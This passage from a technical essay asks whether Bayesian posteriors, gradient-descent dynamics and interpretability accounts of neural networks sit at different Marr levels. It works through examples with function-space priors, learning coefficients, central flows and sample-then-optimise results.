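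The two-column arrangement has a precedent in a comment by Keith Nishihara that Poggio printed with a 2012 paper. Poggio wanted to add learning to Marr's list as a level above computation, partly because an engineer who knows how to make a machine learn to recognize objects can build one without knowing which algorithm it will end up using. Nishihara suggested giving learning its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, next to those of a vision module. Joel Leibo, in another comment, doubted that anyone could completely describe a complex system at a level called "learning". Poggio allowed that such alternatives might be logically better, but kept his list because he wanted it to reflect what scientists now count as understanding. Nishihara's version suits neural networks better, since all three of Marr's questions apply to learning.

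### Which system each account describes

The Bayesian account describes the learning process, because it starts from a dataset and ends with a distribution over weights or functions. The dynamics account describes the same system, because it follows the weights from their initial to their final values. The two accounts could therefore describe that system at two of Marr's levels.

The representation account usually describes the trained network. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who organized the methods of neuroscience and interpretability by Marr's levels, give an example with three claims, all about one trained language model. The claims are that the model can complete sentences grammatically, that it does so by finding the subject, checking whether it is singular or plural and choosing a verb to match, and that a certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.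 They also note that mechanistic interpretability mainly concerns trained networks, while a newer field, developmental interpretability, studies training. Researchers in that field often use singular learning theory, a mathematical framework that takes a Bayesian perspective on how the shape of the loss affects learning.

The simple assignment, which puts the Bayesian account at the top, gradient descent in the middle and circuits at the bottom, therefore doesn't describe three levels of one system. If it did, the circuits would carry out gradient descent, as a cash register's toothed wheels carry out addition. But a grass-detecting circuit only turns pixels into evidence for a label.

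This division has exceptions. Ku and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fitted a simple Bayesian model to GPT-4's predictions about how long things last, in order to infer GPT-4's prior assumptions about durations. The hypotheses in that analysis are durations, not settings of the weights, so it is a Bayesian account of a trained network. Trained language models can also learn from examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed, so a trained network may itself contain a learning process. Some theories of training also describe the internal structure of the finished network. For instance, theorists have explained neural collapse as the arrangement that minimizes a standard classification loss plus a small penalty on large weights.

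A network saved at training step 1,000 has fixed weights and turns photographs into labels, while the learning procedure updates those weights to produce the network at step 1,001. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest another objection to treating these as separate systems. They call models "snapshots of time-evolving processes", so perhaps there is only one system, which changes over time. They also complain that much AI research analyzes a model's behavior after training instead of asking why it emerged. Yet much of what they ask for depends on the distinction. They want researchers to predict outcomes from early signs in training and to intervene when training goes wrong, and both tasks require a theory of how the learning procedure produces the trained network.

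Simon and colleagues make two comparisons that imply different relationships between training and the trained network. In the first, the theory of training is the physics of deep learning and interpretability is its biology. This suggests that the two fields describe the same system in more or less detail, as a physicist and a biologist might describe the same bird. In the second, they hope that training will explain a network's mechanisms as evolution explains those of organisms. The second comparison fits training better, because evolution is the history that produced the bird, and even a complete description of the bird's atoms would not include that history.

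So the usual versions of the three accounts don't all describe the same system. This makes some of their agreement easier to explain, since descriptions of a car factory and an engine can both be true. The accounts can still conflict, because they all have implications for the final weights, and an experiment on the trained network can refute a Bayesian prediction about what training will produce. The systems are also not loosely connected in Marr's sense, because the code, the photographs and the random seed together determine the weights, although the weights alone don't show how they were produced.

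### Five published assignments

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to neural networks often don't say whether they mean the learning process or the trained network. Davies and Khakzar (2024) raised this problem in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observing that earlier authors, including Hamrick and Mohamed, had applied the levels to the learning process. Saying that an Atari-playing program uses Q-learning describes how it learns, but not whether its trained network represents the ball and the paddle.

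Applying the levels to the trained network instead helps little at first. Davies and Khakzar argued that, without some interpretation, only "trivial applications" are possible, in which the representations are lists of activations and the algorithm is the forward pass, the layer-by-layer calculation of the output. This description is correct, but it fits a language model and a network that sorts X-rays equally well. To say more, researchers have to find out which properties the activations represent and what the network does with them. To identify the properties, they might train a probe, a small classifier that tries, for example, to predict from a language model's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb.

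Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, applied Marr's levels to large language models. She put the training algorithm and the trained model together at the algorithmic level, with processors and memory below them. She considers the scheme useful but calls it a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that exposes details it was supposed to hide. She writes that drawing a line between levels "tends to be a choice that needs to be argued for". Her own placement illustrates the difficulty, because a question about "the algorithm" of a language model could refer to the training algorithm, which turns text into weights, or to the trained model, which turns a prompt into a reply.

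| Source | Computational level | Algorithmic level | Implementation level | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and Mohamed, on the deep Q-network | Maximize reward | Q-learning | Network architecture, optimizer | Learning process |
| Hamrick and Mohamed, on the convolutional network inside it | Turn images into a compact description that ignores shifts in position | Network architecture | Processors | Network |
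| Davies and Khakzar | The intended relation between inputs and outputs | Features and learned algorithms, after interpretation | A physical or software medium | Trained network |
| Ku and colleagues | Training objective, ideal solutions | Representations and processes inferred from behavior | Units and circuits | Trained network, apart from the objective |
| Angelou | The model's task | Training algorithm and trained model | Hardware | Both |
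| Simon and colleagues | The study of behavior, capabilities and goals | Interpretability | The mechanics of training | Both |

### Is the disagreement harmless?

In the table, Hamrick and Mohamed place a network's architecture at the implementation level in one row and at the algorithmic level in the next. The level changes because they first analyze the whole game-playing program and then "zoom" in on the part that processes images. That part implements the larger system's algorithm, but it is itself an algorithm when considered alone.

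*Marr's Three Levels* gives a general reason not to worry about such cases. It treats the levels as three kinds of question one can ask about a system at any scale, and it allows one program to implement another, so implementation need not mean hardware. In Broadbent's earlier dispute with Rumelhart and McClelland, it sees "no point in fighting over" whose theory was really the algorithmic one.

*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), a defense of symbolic theories of the mind, identifies a second source of purely verbal disagreement. "Implementation" can mean running an algorithm on a computational architecture, such as a processor with a memory, or building that architecture out of physical materials. The paper therefore recommends four levels, with architecture between algorithms and physical technology. On this view, a network of units and connections is an architecture.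 Ku and colleagues put circuits at the implementation level and Angelou puts processors there, but they use the word in different senses and could agree on the facts.

Ku and colleagues explain a trained model's behavior by its training objective, which is the goal of the learning process. This is a reasonable starting point, and it correctly predicted that GPT-4 would do better when the right answer was a common string. But in the dog and cat classifier, the grass rule and the shape rule fit the objective equally well, so we can't infer from it which function the network computes. The claim that a trained network has the same goal as the learning process is empirical and may be false.

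Placing training at the implementation level is more misleading. A cash register still adds if its wheels are replaced with transistors. Similarly, if training implemented a trained network's algorithm, one might expect to be able to change the training procedure without changing the algorithm. Sometimes that happens, but a different learning rate might also produce a network that uses shape where the first used grass. Simon and colleagues call their comparison with Marr only rough, and the rest of their argument doesn't depend on it. Taken literally, though, the comparison is wrong however "implementation" is defined, because training has finished and is not part of how the network now works.

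Researchers can also disagree about levels when they are all describing the trained network. Davies and Khakzar study circuits as part of the algorithm, while Ku and colleagues and He and colleagues assign them to implementation. Ku and colleagues admit that neural networks blur the boundary between these levels, and placing features and circuits on one side of it requires a separate argument. A theorist therefore can't assign a theory to a level from Marr's definitions alone, but must first say which system the theory describes and which of that system's operations count as basic steps. Marr could usually leave the system unstated because examples like his cash register involve no training.

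## Whether a Bayesian posterior is a computational-level account

The simple assignment puts the Bayesian account at the computational level of the learning process. Whether it belongs there depends on what a theorist means by saying that a posterior explains what a network learned. The formulas are the same in either case, so this section starts with them.

### The posterior over weights

Most classifiers give each possible label a probability. For one training example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 0.69 if it was 0.5. Let Lₙ(w) be the average loss of a network with weights w over n training examples. The probability that this network assigns to all n correct labels together is then exp(−n Lₙ(w)), and Bayes' rule gives

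p(w | D) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)),

where D is the data and φ(w) is the prior density of the weights.

Because n is in the exponent, small differences in fit become large differences in likelihood as n grows. If one network gives each correct label a probability of 0.95 and another gives each 0.90, the likelihood favors the first network by a factor of about 220 after 100 photographs and about 3 × 10²³ after 1,000.

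### From weights to functions

A theorist who wants to know what a network will do needs probabilities for functions rather than for weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, define the function-space prior as

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(w) = f] φ(w) dw,

where N(w) is the function that the network computes with weights w, and the bracket equals 1 if that function is f and 0 otherwise. To estimate P(f), an experimenter draws random weights many times, without any training, and counts how often the network computes f. A function here is the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed set of inputs. Two networks that give the same labels with different confidence therefore compute the same function.

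If a function fits the data only when it labels every training example correctly, its likelihood is 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. The posterior probability of a function that fits is then its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Suppose 2,500 of a million random networks label all the dog and cat photographs correctly, and of those, 2,000 follow the grass rule and two follow the shape rule. The posterior probability is about 80% for the grass rule and 0.08% for the shape rule.

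### The learning coefficient

Counting works when a function is a list of labels, but not when it is a set of exact numerical outputs, because random weights will almost never reproduce those outputs exactly. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory handles this case by measuring how much of weight space comes close to the best outputs. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines V(ε) as the volume of weights near a solution w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so a relatively large part of weight space computes nearly the same function as w*.

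In the toy network with one weight, the loss was (2w − 6)². Making ε 100 times smaller makes the range of acceptable weights 10 times narrower, so λ is 1/2. In the version with two weights, where only their sum matters, the acceptable weights form a strip along a line. The strip also becomes 10 times narrower, so λ is still 1/2 even though the network has an extra weight. For a network with the loss w⁴, the range becomes only about 3.2 times narrower, so λ is 1/4.

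In a regular statistical model, each weight has a distinct effect on the predictions, and λ is half the number of weights. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), most machine learning models are singular. At some settings, their weights can change in certain directions with almost no effect on the predictions, and λ can then be much smaller than half the number of weights.

Watanabe used λ to approximate the free energy of a region of weight space:

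Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw ≈ n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n.

The integral covers the region around w*, and the region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−Fₙ), so a lower free energy means a more probable region. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral. The rest occupy a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ, and each contributes about exp(−n Lₙ(w*)). Multiplying these and taking the negative logarithm gives the approximation, and the log n term comes from the volume. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes the full theorem as a far-reaching generalization of the Laplace approximation, a standard method that treats each peak of a posterior as a bell curve. The full theorem also has a term in log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

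The two terms favor different solutions when a simple solution fits slightly worse than a complicated one. Suppose a few of the dogs in the training photographs are indoors, so the loss per photograph is 0.05 for the grass rule and 0.03 for the shape rule. Suppose also that λ is 10 for the grass rule and 30 for the shape rule.

| Photographs (n) | Grass rule: 0.05n + 10 log n | Shape rule: 0.03n + 30 log n | More probable |
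|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 + 69 = 119 | 30 + 207 = 237 | Grass |
| 10,000 | 500 + 92 = 592 | 300 + 276 = 576 | Shape |
| 100,000 | 5,000 + 115 = 5,115 | 3,000 + 345 = 3,345 | Shape |

The posterior switches from grass to shape at about 9,100 photographs, because the penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to n while the penalty for complexity grows only with log n. If the two rules fitted equally well, there would be no switch. *Patterning* (2026) notes that λ determines which rule the posterior favors in that case.

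The learning coefficient, λ, also measures how well an ideal Bayesian learner predicts. Such a learner averages the predictions of all possible weights according to their posterior probability. If some setting of the weights matches the true probabilities exactly, the learner's expected loss on new examples exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) gives this result with its smaller correction terms. With a λ of 10 and 1,000 training examples, the excess is about 0.01.

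### Three readings

A theorist who explains a trained network with these formulas could be making any of three claims.

On the normative reading, the posterior is what an ideal learner should infer from the data, given the prior. This answers Marr's question of what is computed and why, since the learner computes a posterior from a prior and a dataset, and there are general arguments that this is the right computation. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, call Bayesian inference the optimal way to deal with uncertainty when computation is unlimited. One argument they cite is the Dutch book theorem, which shows that a gambler whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Like Marr's appeal to what shoppers would accept from a cash register, such arguments justify a function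 without mentioning any procedure.

On the as-if reading, training real networks usually produces the functions that are probable under the posterior, as if an ideal learner had chosen them. This describes a relation between the inputs and outputs of learning, which is the "what" of Marr's computational level, but it doesn't explain why that relation is appropriate.

The sampling reading adds a mechanism: each training run draws a set of weights at random from the posterior, and this explains why the network learns the function it does. An engineer could build a learning process that literally does this by drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping the first set that labels every training example correctly. Gradient descent works differently, but its random batches might still move the weights so that they end up in each region with its posterior probability, and whether they do is a question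 about the algorithm.

Suppose the posterior gives the grass rule 60% and the shape rule 40%, and the team shows a cat on a lawn. An ideal learner would combine the rules and call the animal a dog with 60% confidence. If the as-if reading is correct, about 60 of 100 separately trained networks will follow the grass rule, and each of those may be almost certain that the animal is a dog. The sampling reading predicts the same 60 networks, so the count can't establish that reading. To test it, researchers would have to study how training reaches its results, for example by checking whether the starting weights still influence the outcome.

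The psychologists Bowers and Davis (2012) drew a similar distinction in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. They separated methodological Bayesians, who use the ideal solution as a benchmark for human performance, from theoretical Bayesians, who claim that the mind carries out or approximates Bayesian computations at the algorithmic level. By their test, an algorithm is Bayesian only if it stores priors as probability distributions, computes likelihoods and multiplies the two, for at least some alternative hypotheses. This test is too strict for the sampling reading, because the engineer's draw-and-check program samples exactly from the posterior without ever storing or multiplying a probability.

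The opposite mistake is to count a system as Bayesian too easily. Haefner and colleagues point out that information about probabilities is already present at the retina, "because one can always apply Bayes rule". They add that the brain represents this information only if later processes use it. Similarly, anyone with a prior and a dataset can define a posterior for a training run, whether or not that posterior is related to where gradient descent goes.

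### Do random networks favor simple functions?

Any of these readings can explain why networks do well on new data only if the prior favors functions that suit the data. Mingard and colleagues tested this on Boolean functions that take a string of seven digits, each zero or one, and return a single zero or one. There are 128 such strings and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and calculated how far a standard compression method could shorten them. The outputs of a function that always returns 0 compress to almost nothing, while random-looking outputs hardly compress at all.

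They drew 100 million random settings of the weights for a network with 10 layers and 40 units in each hidden layer, and recorded which function each setting produced. The prior probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity K. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, this preference for simple functions hardly depended on the spread of the initial weights. For networks with tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1, the preference weakened when the standard deviation of the initial weights, σ, was raised from 1 to 8. A large σ puts these networks into what physicists call a chaotic regime.

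Next they trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks with σ = 1 did far better than chance on simple targets, and the networks with σ = 8 did significantly worse than those with σ = 1. Over 1,000 runs, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target when σ was 1 and more complex when σ was 8. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly.

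The networks with σ = 8 did worse even though they too had a strong preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But each additional bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what the experimenters measured at σ = 1. If the probability instead falls by a factor of only 2^0.8 per bit, the total probability of functions at a given complexity rises by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, over 100 bits. A random network will then nearly always compute a complex function, although any particular complex function is still very improbable.

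In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) describes the same preference in another way. When the functions are ranked by prior probability, the probability of each is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Mingard argues that a prior has to follow this law for a network to learn efficiently.

Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on small samples of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). Performance again fell as σ rose, and for the digits they showed that the prior moved towards complex functions. When they replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the networks with the stronger preference for simplicity lost some of their advantage. They could not calculate the likelihoods directly for networks this large, so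 the case that the prior explains the results is weaker here and rests on the resemblance to the Boolean experiments.

Even the Boolean experiments leave some doubt about what causes the change in performance. Raising σ changes the prior, but it also changes where gradient descent starts and which gradients it encounters, so we would expect performance to change on a dynamics account too. Mingard and colleagues give better evidence for the prior's role by multiplying it by an estimated likelihood, which reproduces the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks' functions. They claim only to explain why large networks generalize at all. They allow that stochastic gradient descent may have useful biases of its own, and think such biases probably account for much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4.

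### The complaint that Bayesian models fit anything

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, complained that Bayesian models of the mind are "significantly unconstrained". They said theorists seldom measured the environment that was supposed to justify their assumptions and ignored most data about mental processes. They were criticizing "Bayesian Fundamentalism", the attempt to explain behavior from rational principles alone. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that no such fundamentalists existed and that Bayesian researchers cared a great deal about algorithms and representations.

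Bowers and Davis made the complaint more specific. A Bayesian model of decisions has a prior, a likelihood and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and they argued that theorists adjust all three after seeing the results. In one of their examples, people see objects as moving more slowly when contrast is low. A 2002 model explained this with a prior that objects tend to move slowly, which has more influence when the visual evidence is poor. Its creators admitted having no direct evidence for that prior. Other researchers then found that low contrast can make objects seem faster at high speeds. Defenders of the Bayesian model answered that it could fit such data too, with a prior that rises at high speeds.

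In another example, soccer goalkeepers stop more penalty kicks if they wait to see where the ball is going, but nearly all jump early. Researchers concluded that jumping early is optimal anyway, because a goalkeeper feels worse about a goal after standing still than after jumping. Bowers and Davis accepted that this was plausible but objected that if goalkeepers had waited, the same researchers could have called that optimal too, using a utility function that counts only goals.

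Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) distinguished models from frameworks in their reply, *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. A model makes particular assumptions about a particular phenomenon, and an experiment can refute it. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and researchers judge it by whether those models are useful. On this view, the Bayesian framework is unfalsifiable in the same harmless way as the germ theory of disease. They added that connectionists have just as many choices, including the architecture, learning algorithm, initialization and training set. Bayesian theorists have to state their priors openly, whereas a neural network's learning algorithm can amount to an unstated prior on its weights.

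They also argued that a Bayesian model need not compete with a model of mechanisms, just as aerodynamics doesn't compete with an account of a bird's muscles and bones. In a footnote they conceded that a correct mechanistic account should fit the data better, because an ideal solution leaves out the deviations that real mechanisms cause. In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis doubted that the Bayesian explanation always adds something to the observation that people perform nearly optimally.

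The distinction between models and frameworks is sound, but it doesn't answer the complaint about motion perception, because theorists there were repairing a particular model after it had failed. Griffiths and colleagues also gave a better answer, which is to measure the prior separately. They cited a study of how people predict everyday quantities, in which the researchers took the priors from real-world data before comparing the model with people's answers.

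### When the prior can be measured

Researchers can measure a network's prior far more directly than a person's. The architecture and the distribution of initial weights determine it completely, and an experimenter can sample it before training. If trained networks then learn improbable functions, the theorist can't propose a different prior without describing a different network. This makes the as-if reading falsifiable, at least for small networks. "Networks learn in a Bayesian way" is a framework in the sense of Griffiths and colleagues, but a prediction about how often networks with σ = 1 will learn each function from 64 given inputs is a model.

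A theorist still has to decide how to measure complexity, how to approximate the likelihood, and when to stop training and read off the function. Mingard and colleagues report that several complexity measures gave similar results, and that their predictions changed little when they varied one step in the approximation. Mingard's thesis also analyzes a small model in which weight decay, a common training option that keeps shrinking the weights, strengthens the preference for simple functions. A theorist might respond to such findings by inferring an "effective prior" from the functions that training produces. This is a greater danger than the freedom in the other choices, because such a prior could usefully summarize those functions but would no longer explain them. It would also be open to the same objection as the revised prior for motion.

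Measuring the prior settles less for the normative reading, because it determines which posterior belongs to a network but not whether an ideal learner should start from that prior. Engineers usually choose the initial weights to make training stable, not to express beliefs about the world. A learner could start from the prior of the σ = 8 networks, follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still predict badly. All learners perform equally well on average over all possible functions, so any learner that does well on some functions does worse on others. An answer to Marr's question of why the computation is appropriate must therefore mention the data as well as Bayes' rule. Mingard and colleagues answer that the data people care about tend to have simple structure, which a prior like that of the σ = 1 networks matches. With that addition, the normative reading is a computational-level explanation and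 goes beyond the near-optimality that Bowers and Davis criticized.

The sampling reading is the most vulnerable to Jones and Love's complaint about neglected mechanisms. Its defenders can't use the comparison with aerodynamics, because they are making a claim about the mechanism itself. They need data from inside the training process, and a successful account of the training dynamics could prove them wrong.

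Singular learning theory gives a theorist less room to adjust the prior, because λ doesn't depend on the exact prior density as long as it is positive at all the optimal weights. But the theorem is about the posterior, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. In the dogs-and-cats example, the posterior switches from grass to shape at about 9,100 photographs. If a team trained on 10,000 photographs and gradient descent still returned the grass rule in run after run, the normative claim about what an ideal learner would infer would still be true, but the as-if and sampling claims would be false.

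## Whether gradient training carries out Bayesian inference

On the simple assignment of Marr's levels, training computes a posterior, and gradient descent is the algorithm that computes it. The learning rate, batch size and order in which a network learns things are then details of the algorithm, so they should not affect how often training produces each function. Researchers can test this on small networks by training the same network thousands of times and counting how often it learns each function.

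### What dynamics accounts explain

Theorists who study training dynamics mainly want to explain implicit bias, the preference of a training procedure for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A standard example is a classifier that separates two groups of points with a straight line. If there is a gap between the groups, many lines separate them perfectly. According to *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), Soudry and colleagues demonstrated in 2018 that SGD finds the separating line farthest from the nearest points, although the programmer never specified that goal.

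The order of learning matters because training eventually stops. Mingard gives a formula for a linear model, in which training changes only the coefficients of a fixed set of features. After t steps, a feature's coefficient has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−ηρt) of the distance from zero to its final value, where η is the learning rate and ρ measures how strongly the feature varies across the data. Suppose η is 0.1, and ρ is 1 for grassy texture and 0.01 for ear shape. After 50 steps, the coefficient for grass has covered 99% of the distance and the coefficient for ears only 5%. If the team stops training then, its classifier will rely on grass.

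The starting weights also matter, as the toy network with two weights showed. The learning rate has a less obvious effect, because in simple textbook problems it changes only how quickly training reaches a solution.

### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explained how the learning rate changes the path of training in terms of curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. The one-weight toy network has the loss (2w − 6)², whose curvature is 8 everywhere. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from w to the solution, 3, by 1 − 8η. With η = 0.1 the factor is 0.2, so w quickly approaches 3. With η = 0.3 the factor is −1.4, so w jumps from 0 to 7.2, then to −2.88, then to 11.2, and never settles. In general, gradient descent becomes unstable in any direction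 where the curvature exceeds 2/η.

In a real network, the curvature varies with position and direction. The sharpness, S(w), is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on part of the CIFAR-10 photographs with η = 0.01. The sharpness rose until it reached the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss went up. Training then moved into a region where the sharpness was below 200, and the swings died down instead of diverging. This cycle kept repeating, while the loss fell in the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

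To see why the sharpness falls, suppose the weights swing around a point w by a distance x along the sharpest direction, u. The gradient they encounter is approximately

∇L(w) + x S(w) u + ½ x² ∇S(w).

The middle term changes sign when the weights cross to the other side, so it produces the swings but cancels out over time. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, and this term therefore pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Averaging over the swings gives the central flow, a smooth path that the weights follow over the long run:

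dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½ σ²(t) ∇S(w)],

where σ²(t) is the variance of the swings. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero, and the path is ordinary gradient flow, the path gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. At the threshold, σ² takes whatever value stops the sharpness from rising further. A more general version handles several unstable directions at once. In the vision transformer, the weights stayed close to the central flow throughout the run but moved far away from gradient flow.

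The learning rate therefore sets how fast the weights move and also confines their path to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. This can determine which solution gradient descent reaches, whereas the posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁w₂, and its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. With the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the sharpness at any solution is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, so gradient descent can settle at either solution. With η = 0.5 the threshold is 4, so it can't settle at (2, 0.5).

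These two solutions compute the same function, so the example doesn't yet count against a posterior over functions. In a larger network, solutions with different sharpness can give different answers on new inputs, but Cohen and colleagues chose not to study how well networks do on new data. They derived the flow informally and only for full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset. They found the flow becomes less accurate at very high learning rates and after large spikes in the loss.

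### A case where the match is exact

For some models, gradient descent is an algorithm for sampling from a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) describes a result that Matthews and colleagues proved in 2017 for linear models with more weights than examples and no noise in the data. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior and gradient descent runs until the error is zero, the final weights are an exact sample from the posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) calls this strategy "sample-then-optimise".

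A model with two weights shows why it works. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has input x = (3, 4) and correct output 10. The weights have independent normal priors, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

The gradient always points along (3, 4), because each weight affects the output in proportion to its own input, so gradient descent can move the weights only along that direction. A run that starts at (1, 0) gives an output of 3, which is 7 too low. Gradient descent corrects this by moving the weights by 7/25 of (3, 4), where 25 is 3² + 4², to (1.84, 1.12). A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1.2, 1.6).

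We can split any pair of weights into a part along (3, 4) and a part at right angles to it. The training example determines the first part completely and gives no information about the second. Under this prior the two parts are independent, so Bayes' rule fixes the first part and leaves the distribution of the second as it was. Gradient descent does the same to each starting point. The final weights have mean (1.2, 1.6) and covariance matrix

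[[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]],

and these are the mean and covariance of the posterior. Each run returns one sample. If every run started at (0, 0), they would all return the posterior mean instead.

In this model, the posterior correctly describes what the procedure computes, and gradient descent describes how it does so. Any learning rate small enough for training to converge gives the same result.

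Suppose an engineer makes the first weight's learning rate four times the second's. The weights then move along (12, 4) instead of (3, 4), and the average final weights are about (2.31, 0.77). These weights still fit the example perfectly, but their average prediction for the input (1, 0) is 2.31 instead of 1.2. The prior and the data haven't changed, so the posterior hasn't either, and gradient descent no longer samples from it. The engineer can restore the match by also making the first weight's initial variance four times larger. Gradient descent then samples exactly from the posterior for that new prior.

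A Bayesian theorist might try to restore the match by choosing a different prior instead of changing the network. For the training input (3, 4), a prior with variances of about 3.08 and 0.77 gives exactly the distribution that the engineer's procedure produces. For the input (4, 3), however, the variances would have to be about 3.63 and 0.91, and no single bell-curve prior works for both. A prior is supposed to describe what a learner assumes before it sees the data, so an "effective prior" that changes with the training input is not a prior.

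The exact result also requires a different training procedure when the data are noisy, because a learner that expects noise shouldn't fit its training examples perfectly, as plain training to zero error does. The modified procedure adds fresh random noise to the correct outputs before each run and adds a penalty to the loss for moving away from the starting weights. If the noise and the penalty have the right strengths, the final weights are again exact samples from the posterior.

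### Very wide networks

Very wide neural networks can behave almost as if they were linear in their weights. If the weights are random and the layers are extremely wide, the network's outputs follow a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the outputs for any set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. A kernel specifies this distribution by setting how strongly the outputs for each pair of inputs vary together.

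*An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) compares two ways of training such a network with squared error. If training changes only the last layer, the other layers supply fixed random features, so the model is linear and each run draws a function from the Gaussian process posterior, as in the two-weight example. If training changes every layer, as it normally does, the updates depend on a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The trained networks are then no longer samples from a proper posterior.

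The reason is the same as for the engineer's unequal learning rates. Sample-then-optimize requires the kernel that describes how the outputs vary at the start to match the kernel that describes how training changes them, and here the two differ. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) fixes this mismatch by modifying the networks before training. A collection of the modified networks approximates a posterior, but its prior uses the tangent kernel, so it differs from the distribution of ordinary random networks.

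### Random batches as a source of samples

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) may also be connected to the posterior in a way that doesn't depend on random starting weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyzes SGD with a constant learning rate. The weights first approach a low point of the loss, then keep moving around it because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. With suitable settings, these later weights are approximately samples from the posterior.

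*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions under which stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. The Langevin equation describes a particle that rolls downhill while random collisions push it about. If the height of the landscape is C(w), the total loss including a term for the prior, then in the long run the particle visits each point with a density proportional to exp(−C(w)/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, this density is the posterior. SGD would follow the Langevin equation if its gradient noise were equally strong in all directions and the same everywhere in weight space.

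Large networks often violate this condition. If a network fits every training example exactly under squared error, the gradient is zero for every batch, so the noise disappears and the weights stop moving. Cohen and colleagues also object that equations of this kind reduce to gradient flow when the batch is the whole dataset, and that gradient flow poorly describes training at the edge of stability.

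The temperature also matters for whether the posterior is a good ideal. Lowering T exaggerates the differences between solutions. If one solution has twice the density of another at T = 1, it has 1,024 times the density at T = 0.1. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that such "cold" posteriors predicted better than the true posterior. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the claim that the standard prior and likelihood describe a good learner. *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, questioned whether the result was due to the posterior itself or to the way it was sampled. Wenzel and colleagues had used Langevin dynamics without the Metropolis adjustment, which rejects some moves to correct the errors caused by finite step sizes. They had reported some diagnostics, but exact sampling from the posterior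 of a deep network is not feasible, so it is difficult to tell whether the posterior predicts poorly or was poorly approximated.

### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues avoided sampling weights by comparing functions. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They trained it on 10,000 images until it made no training errors, then recorded how it labelled 100 test images. They counted each list of 100 labels as one function. About 1.3 × 10³⁰ such lists are possible, and all are compatible with perfect performance on the training images.

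They repeated this a million times with new starting weights. They also drew a million samples from the posterior of the corresponding Gaussian process, which approximates a Bayesian neural network with the same architecture. If SGD had a strong bias of its own, the functions it found should have differed considerably from the sampled ones.

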